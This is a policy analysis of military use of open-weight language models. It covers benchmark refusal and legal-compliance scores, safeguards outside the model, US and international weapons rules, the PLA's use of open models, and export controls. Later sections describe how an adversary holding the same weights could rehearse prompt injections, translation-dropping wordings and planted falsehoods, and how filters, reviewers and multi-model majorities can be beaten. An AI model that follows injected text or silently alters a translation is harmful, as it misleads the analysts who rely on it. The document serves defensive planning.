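The results in *WARBENCH* support this. The three smallest models refused about 1% of the scenarios but followed the law in only 31% to 38.5% of the situations that tested it. They often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When their weights were rounded to four bits, their legal compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios and scored 92% on legal compliance, while GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often and scored slightly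 lower, at 88.5%. The small models were also poor at tactics, so their legal failures probably reflect general weakness rather than a lack of refusals. The scores deserve some caution because three of the nine models tested also did the grading, using checklists that military lawyers had written.

FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only the behaviours that stop troops from carrying out a mission. They say that many others, in areas such as harassment, the disclosure of personal information and unlawful impersonation, "can and should be preserved". A ministry that follows this advice should test the model after every round of tuning, using one set of lawful requests that it should answer and one set of unlawful requests that it should refuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard tests often miss the damage that tuning does to safeguards.

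### Safeguards outside the model

A ministry has to build the other safeguards itself, however it handles refusals. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Safeguard | Who answers for it | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The network's security officer; unit commanders decide who needs an account | People who have left still have accounts; answers quote files the user may not open |
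| Logs | The server team keeps them; an inspector from outside that team reads them | The server has handled more requests than the log records; nobody has opened the log for months |
| Filters | The engineers run them; commanders and lawyers approve the rules | Planted improper requests get through, or staff take their work to other tools |
| Human approval | The commander who acts on the output | Approvals speed up, rejections almost stop, and planted errors pass |
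| Legal review | The ministry's weapons lawyers, and the official who approves the system for use | The software has changed since the review, or feeds a weapon that the review did not cover |

**Access rules** have to be enforced by the software around the model. In March 2026 scientists from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere found that agents they had built from Claude or Kimi showed "unauthorized compliance with non-owners" and disclosed sensitive information, Defense One reports. EdgeRunner's founder, Tyler Saltsman, uses such findings to sell WarClaw as a safer product, but this one applies to both open and closed models. If the search program fetches only documents that the user may already open, the model has no others to reveal. Access to training data is harder to restrict, because a model tuned on secret reports may repeat parts of them to anyone. Every user therefore needs clearance for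 the tuning material.

**Logs** let a military see what people ask the model, as a vendor can when it hosts the model. They also let investigators see what the model received and replied before a mistake. The log will be one of the most sensitive files on the network, since it shows what the ministry wants to know. A laptop in the field can send its log only when it reconnects, so misuse there may go unnoticed for weeks.

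**Filters** check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate, smaller model that compares answers with military rules and passes doubtful ones to a person. Such a checker will make many mistakes. On the researchers' own three-choice questions, the models they tested averaged between 81% and 95%, and did worse at weighing competing duties than at spotting facts.

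Improper requests are also rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose staff send 10,000 requests a day and five are improper. A filter that catches 90% of improper requests and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones will flag about 104 a day, only four or five of them improper. If the filter blocks everything it flags, about 100 proper requests a day go unanswered. Sending flagged requests to an inspector instead of blocking them causes less harm, except when a user asks for something on a short list of things no one should ever get.

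**Human approval** works only if the person has time to disagree. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a system proposes 200 targets in a 12-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes, one officer can check only 72 of them. An officer who must decide on all 200 has less than four minutes for each and will probably end up trusting the system.

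A commander can test how well officers check proposed targets by planting errors among the proposals, as long as the software stops anyone from acting on the planted ones. If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing roughly 40% of the real ones too. The commander then has to add officers or accept fewer targets.

### Weapons reviews and the current rules

When a model's output leads to the use of force, lawyers have to examine the system before anyone fields it. The United States is revising its rules for this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*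 (2026).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version had appeared in public by early December. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, and requires testing and "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An open-weight model on the military's own computers easily meets that condition because the company that made it cannot interfere with it, but this also leaves the company unable to detect abuse.

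The memorandum also replaced a Biden-era one that had put more weight on human rights and privacy. The new text gives agencies little information on how to protect those rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. EPIC is a privacy campaign group that had opposed much of the administration's AI policy, but the memorandum does leave the detail to later guidance, some of it classified.

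A language model may fall outside the weapons rules altogether. The directive applies its test for autonomy to systems that can select and attack targets without further human action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still take this to mean drones and missiles, and overlook the software that picks targets and directs those weapons. CSIS wants the update to cover any software that can do this. Even that definition would miss a model that drafts a list for an officer to approve, however quickly the officer approves it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the directive only needs tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons.

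Congress has taken a modest step and is considering larger ones. A law in force requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives the directive, and why, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The law also adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's reporting on lethal autonomous weapons.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would go further, requiring systems to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. These provisions resemble the safeguards in the table above and would apply whether a model's weights are open or closed. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work against an adapting enemy, but the administration has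 proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most US allies but not the United States, obliges each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. It does not exempt software, though governments can disagree about when a program becomes a "means of warfare". The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the existing framework for lethal autonomous weapons "contested and incomplete", and recommend human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life.

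Oversight throughout a system's life is especially important for a military that holds its own weights, because its engineers can retune the model in an afternoon and the lawyers may have reviewed only the previous version. A ministry could require a new review whenever the weights, filters or connected systems change in a way that affects targeting, and use checksums to confirm that the version in service is the one the lawyers reviewed.

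### The translating ministry's safeguards

The translating ministry first needs to know how often its model refuses. EdgeRunner tested one relative of each of the ministry's models, a tuned Mistral Small and Gemma 3 27B, and both refused a large share of the veterans' questions. Translating a manual is a different request from asking how to build a bomb, so the ministry has to run its own test with translation requests.

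Suppose engineers test Mistral Large 3 on 200 captured manuals, threats and propaganda leaflets, and it refuses ten. If 60 such documents arrive each day, a linguist will need to handle about three, which costs less than altering the model and testing it again. If it refuses 80 of the 200, there would be 24 refusals a day, and altering the model might be worth a small loss of accuracy.

A model that softens a threat or leaves out the paragraph on detonators without saying so does more damage than one that refuses, because a refusal is visible. The linguists should look for such changes in the 200 test documents. The nightly comparison with Gemma may catch some later cases, but not if both models leave out the same passage.

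The ministry can prevent most misuse by limiting what the system accepts. The interface could accept only documents and return a translation or a summary. An insider could still paste in a question as if it were a document, but the log would record it. The security officer would give accounts only to staff with clearance for the reports used to tune the model, and an inspector from another department would read a sample of the log each week.

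A translation model is not a weapon, so it probably needs no review under Article 36. That could change, even if the model stays the same, if targeting staff began to feed translated intercepts straight into their target lists, because a missing "not" could then send a missile to the wrong place. The engineers who control the model's connections to other systems would be the first to learn of such a plan, so the ministry should forbid them to connect the model to the target lists until its lawyers have reviewed the plan.

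## Planning for an adversary that has the same weights

The adversary whose messages the ministry intercepts and translates can download Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 as easily as the ministry did. Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, under whatever rules their governments set, while a defence ministry decides whether to use weights that are already public. Critics who cite the adversary's access as a reason for armed forces to avoid open-weight models, as they often do, confuse these two decisions.

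The adversary can download Mistral's model from Hugging Face whether or not the ministry uses it. But using it to read 3,000 reports a day gives a hostile intelligence service a good reason to spend months looking for the model's weak points, which it would have little reason to do if none of its opponents used the model.

A state can publish a national model and also give it to its army. Most defense ministries, though, don't decide whether a model is published, and can only plan for attacks from adversaries that have the same weights.

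### What China's military has done with open models

In the best-known Chinese case, researchers from two civilian universities and the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) Academy of Military Sciences described ChatBIT, a model for analysing news, social media and other public sources, in June 2024. They had built it on a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, an American model from Meta, although Meta's terms barred military use. They expected it to help with intelligence, strategic planning and command decisions, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025). They also warned that language models make up too much information for analysts to rely on them directly.

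PLA patent applications from late 2024 mention Llama 2 and BLOOM, a model from an international research project, alongside Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. PLA purchasers quickly turned to DeepSeek after it released R1 in January 2025. Haver, who writes for the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement records by late May, though several could refer to the same document. In October Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* puts the number at dozens over six months, on a procurement platform that carries about 25,000 new notices a day.

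Many of the jobs the PLA wants DeepSeek to do would be familiar to Western armed forces. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, draft documents and analyse flight paths, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda.

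In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attack and defence. The range had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the House committees that investigated Chinese models found a notice dated 10 July with similar wording. The committees also found a request from May 2026 for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax that could run on an internal military network with no internet access. The PLA apparently values open weights for the same reason as the translating ministry.

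### Tenders and fielded systems

A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but it may not lead to a working system. Reuters could not establish whether contractors had built all the products in the documents it reviewed. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee received classified briefings, but their public report identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The table sorts some of the cases by how much the public evidence shows.

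| System | Base model | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama, 13 billion weights | Research paper, 2024 |
| Cyber range in Anhui | DeepSeek | Purchase request, March 2025 |
| Translation and document system | DeepSeek | Purchase request, August 2025 |
| P60 autonomous support vehicle | DeepSeek | Unveiled by the state arms maker Norinco, February 2025 |
| TRS's model for public-source intelligence | DeepSeek | Maker names military universities among its customers |

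The claim by TRS, a Chinese software company, comes closest to describing a system in service. But TRS sells the model, and Haver cautions that sellers have reason to exaggerate. The same caution applies to the claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this.

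*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. These requests predate DeepSeek's rise, but later requests that name DeepSeek look similar.

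According to the Jamestown Foundation, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy think R1 is too large for small unmanned platforms in the field. They find that V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes makes risky suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese evaluators complain about small test samples.

The public record therefore suggests that the PLA is experimenting widely with open-weight models and probably using them for some office and intelligence work. It does not show that these models direct Chinese operations. Classified purchases never appear on the public platform, so the PLA may be further along than the tenders suggest.

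### Would withholding American weights slow China?

In 2024 the case for withholding American weights was fairly strong. Many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models from other countries, according to NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*. A rival could download a model instead of paying to train one, use it for military purposes where the developer couldn't monitor it, and partly avoid the effect of American chip controls. ChatBIT is a good example of that concern, although NTIA added that nobody knew how much open models helped rivals do beyond what they could do without them.

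The usual reply, that the PLA now asks for Chinese models and so would lose very little from American restraint, is mostly right. In May 2025, however, a PLA laboratory asked for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek made its 70-billion-weight model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the laboratory was very probably planning to use American weights under a Chinese name. Since then Chinese developers have published stronger models of their own, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier.

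A newly published model helps a rival roughly to the extent that it is better than the best model the rival already has. Publishing another mid-sized American model for translation and summaries would give the PLA almost nothing. Publishing the best closed models would give it a lot, at least in cyber work, where K3 is far behind the top American models. Chinese models are four to eight months behind, so withholding the best weights probably delays the PLA's access to comparable models by about that long with each generation.

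Withholding the weaker models has a drawback too. The translating ministry had few non-Chinese models to choose from, and it would have had fewer if American companies had stopped publishing theirs. Hedlin argues that Washington should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise China will shape the models that everyone else builds on.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop an adversary from training on its outputs. Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of closed OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). One PLA unit wanted a model that understood its software but would not send classified code to a foreign company, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise other code and then trained a Chinese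 model on the summaries, according to ChinaTechNews (2026, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*).

Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 messages per account per day, roughly what a busy office worker might produce, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot. China rejects American accusations of this kind. Trevor Koverko, who runs a data company, says that distilled models remain less capable than the frontier models they learn from, so keeping a model closed still protects part of a lead.

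An American ban on publishing weights would not affect China's own supply either. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Whatever it decides, the PLA can ask a Chinese developer directly for a model. The House committees reported with "moderate confidence" that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau have a channel to Z.ai. They based this on several visits to the company's headquarters but did not say what the visitors discussed.

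### Where export controls can still bite

Export controls on a model's weights come too late once the developer has published them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls still work at the right chokepoints. The ones worth considering are chips, the machines that make chips, and access to unpublished models.

The United States tried to control access to unpublished models in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) interprets the order's quick reversal as a sign that Washington could not sustain it while others offered comparable models. "Comparable" overstates GLM-5.2's ability, since CAISI rated it about level with an American model from six months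 earlier. The order did show that such a control harms allies, who lost the models along with everyone else.

An earlier American rule, from January 2025, covered the weights of advanced models but exempted published ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries outside Washington's group of closest allies a reason to move to open models. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Any future attempt to require a license to publish weights inside the United States may also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) examines this problem.

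Chip controls affect training far more than use. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two Nvidia H100 chips. A PLA laboratory that wanted to run a model of this size asked for sixteen H100s. Training the Swiss model Apertus, which is the same size, took 4,096 chips. Border controls won't reliably stop sixteen chips, but thousands are harder to hide and replace.

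McFaul and Bresnick base their case for chip controls on this dependence. Commercial laboratories develop China's best models, many of them on American-designed chips, and the PLA then uses those models. Slowing the laboratories therefore slows the PLA, and no one has to trace each chip to a military unit. The argument is sound but limited, and they concede that they cannot tell from tenders how many American chips the PLA uses.

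Open-weight models expose a weakness in current US export policy. The United States has allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China since December 2025, and buyers must certify that the chips will not serve military purposes, according to the House Select Committee on China. A commercial laboratory could sign that certification honestly, train a model on the chips and publish the weights. A PLA unit could then download the model without the laboratory having violated its certification.

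Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, says China has more than enough domestic ones for all its military applications. However, Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked academics that cited Nvidia's A100 and 15 that cited Huawei's equivalent, which suggests some demand for Nvidia's chips remains. A PLA colonel who leads a research centre told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI work "to some degree". Smuggling, which CSET describes as large in scale, weakens the controls further. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) concludes that controls, notably those on chip-making equipment, gain time but can no longer determine who leads.

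Gaining time is useful, but none of these controls affects a model that the PLA has already downloaded. A ministry that uses a published model has to assume that its adversary can run the same one.

### What an adversary gains by practising

Anyone trying to trick a closed model has to send each attempt to the vendor, whose staff may notice, close the account and change the filters. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked groups that used its models for hacking, and that it could not have done so if those groups had the weights.

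An adversary with its own copy of the model can test as many wordings as it likes in private, and the model never changes between attempts. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes a model drop a sentence from a translation. On a graphics card that handles a request in 11 seconds, 10,000 attempts take about 31 hours and would almost certainly find at least one wording that works. If the adversary instead had to plant one message a day for the ministry to intercept, a thousand attempts would take nearly three years, and it would rarely learn the results. A model as large as Mistral Large 3 needs a much bigger machine than a graphics card, but a state can buy one.

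An adversary with a copy of the model might practice on it, looking for phrasing that it mistranslates or a prompt injection that it follows. The adversary could also write fake news articles and check that the model's summary contains the intended falsehood. According to Haver, PLA writers already worry that foreign intelligence services will use AI to feed the PLA's analysts convincing fakes.

An opponent that knows which model a headquarters uses as a planning assistant can describe the situation to its own copy and see what the model tends to recommend. This would take very little effort, but it would give the opponent only a rough idea of the likely options, because answers vary between runs and depend on documents the opponent lacks.

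The same risks apply to China, and American and allied services can see from tenders naming DeepSeek which model to practise on. Some Chinese analysts fear that the open parts of the system invite "adversarial manipulation", the Jamestown Foundation reports. Supporters of DeepSeek have proposed watermarks, stronger logins and a form of distributed verification. Watermarks and logins help against leaks and intruders, but they don't protect against a message worded to mislead the model.

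Using a closed model only partly prevents an adversary from practicing attacks on it. The adversary can open accounts under false names and test attacks on the public version, which may resemble the one on a classified network. It can also train an imitation on the public version's answers. In January 2026, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University examined this threat to their own models and proposed ways to hide the reasoning that public answers reveal. The imitation will be imperfect, and the vendor may notice the traffic, whereas an adversary can download an open-weight model and practice on it directly.

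### Whether a trick still works on the tuned model

The ministry's model will differ from the public version. It may have extra training, rounded weights, a glossary attached to each request and instructions that the adversary has never seen. Any of these can foil an attack that worked when the adversary tested it on the public weights.

There appears to be no public figure for how often tricks survive such changes in a military system. Indirect evidence suggests that many would. EdgeRunner's military tuning barely changed how often gpt-oss-20b refused the veterans' questions, and Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* found that planted backdoors outlast several kinds of safety training. Tuning mostly changes the behaviour it targets, and developers can't target a weakness they don't know about. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that adapted models carry the original's training and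 behaviour into other products. However, refusal is a broad behaviour, and a trick that depends on one exact phrase is probably more fragile.

An adversary can try several tricks and needs only one to work on the tuned model. If it tries five, and each has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83% (1 − 0.7^5).

### Secrecy, private tuning and outside checks

The easiest countermeasure is to keep the base model secret, as EdgeRunner has done with the version it built with the US Army. An adversary then has to guess which model was used, and may guess wrong.

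Keeping the choice of model secret helps less than one might hope, because there are few candidates. The translating ministry started with six, so an adversary that practised against all of them would do at most six times the work, and it could easily rule some out. The choice can also leak, because contractors mention their products in press releases and former staff talk. Allies who share intelligence will want to know that the model isn't Chinese. The House committees want suppliers to identify the underlying model to buyers, which would let more people know.

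Private tuning helps more because the adversary has to practise on an approximation, but only while the tuned weights stay private. The intruders who reached customers' weights at Fireworks in November would have gained exact copies. An adversary could also get a copy from a laptop captured in a vehicle, unless the encryption holds. An army that gives tuned models to troops in the field should plan on losing a copy eventually, then retuning and retesting the model.

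Checks outside the model deserve the most effort because they still work after someone has fooled the model. Ordinary software can compare the numbers and place names in the original with those in the translation, or flag a translation that is suspiciously short. An adversary cannot download these checks, but it can guess the obvious ones and write text that passes them, such as text that makes the model change a verb but keep every number.

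Limiting what the model can do also limits the damage an attack can cause. If a translation system can only return text to a linguist, the worst a prompt injection can produce is a false translation. An agent that can send messages or change a supply order could do much more harm after reading the same injected text.

### Several models instead of one

A ministry can also put the same question to several models. Suppose three models each read an intercepted message and answer whether it orders an attack, and the system takes the majority answer. If misleading messages fool each model 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models fail or when all three do:

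3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8%, a little over a quarter of the error rate for one model. Three copies of the same model, by contrast, give the same wrong answer to the same message, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. (Copies can differ slightly when the software picks words at random, but a real weakness will show up in all of them.)

Real models fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that some messages fool all three models, that each model's other failures are independent, and that each model is still fooled 10% of the time overall.

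| Share of each model's failures that all three have in common | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| A tenth | 3.3% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All (three copies of one model) | 10% |

The overlap is probably large. Developers train on many of the same web pages, so a poisoned page or a common misunderstanding can reach several models. Some developers train on the outputs of each other's models, as in the distillation cases. Two products with different names may share a base model, as Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi do. If one program turns scanned pages into text for all three models, its mistakes will affect all three.

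A ministry can measure how often two models fail on the same messages. If each model fails on 100 of 1,000 test messages, independent failures would coincide on about 10. If both models fail on the same 40, the second adds much less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

Even if the three models' errors are completely independent, using all three protects better against accidents than against an adversary that can test its messages beforehand. The 2.8% chance of fooling at least two models is an average over all misleading messages, but the adversary chooses which ones to send. If it has all three models, it can try messages on its own copies until one fools at least two, which would take about 36 attempts on average. To keep the advantage of several models, the ministry needs at least one reader the adversary has no copy of, such as a closed model, a model with unusual private tuning,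 or a linguist.

It also helps if units across a force use different models. Suppose 100 units each use a model to read enemy radio traffic, and a deceptive message has a 10% chance of fooling any given model. If all the units use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 misread the message. With 100 independent models, about ten units would misread it and the other 90 could correct them. No army will maintain 100 models, but two or three would make it much less likely that every unit is wrong at once. Using several models would require extra testing and training, and headquarters would sometimes receive conflicting reports.

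### The translating ministry's own rehearsal

The ministry has one advantage over its adversary, because it can practise attacks on the tuned model while the adversary has only the public one. Its engineers can spend two weeks writing messages meant to mislead their own system, while a linguist checks each translation for errors.

Suppose they write 400 such messages. The tuned Mistral mistranslates 40 and Gemma mistranslates 40, including 16 that both mistranslate in the same way. The nightly comparison with Gemma would miss those 16 and catch the other 24 of Mistral's failures, or 60%. If the two models' failures were independent, they would overlap on only about four messages, and the comparison would catch the 90% that the ministry might have assumed.

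The engineers could add a third reader of a different kind, such as an older commercial program built only for translation, whose files the adversary probably cannot obtain. If it disagreed on 12 of the 16 misleading messages, the other four would still get through. Linguists would have to catch those by reading the originals, which they already do for any intercepted order that someone might act on.

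The engineers should then keep their 400 messages as secret as the tuned weights. The list would tell the adversary exactly which wordings work.
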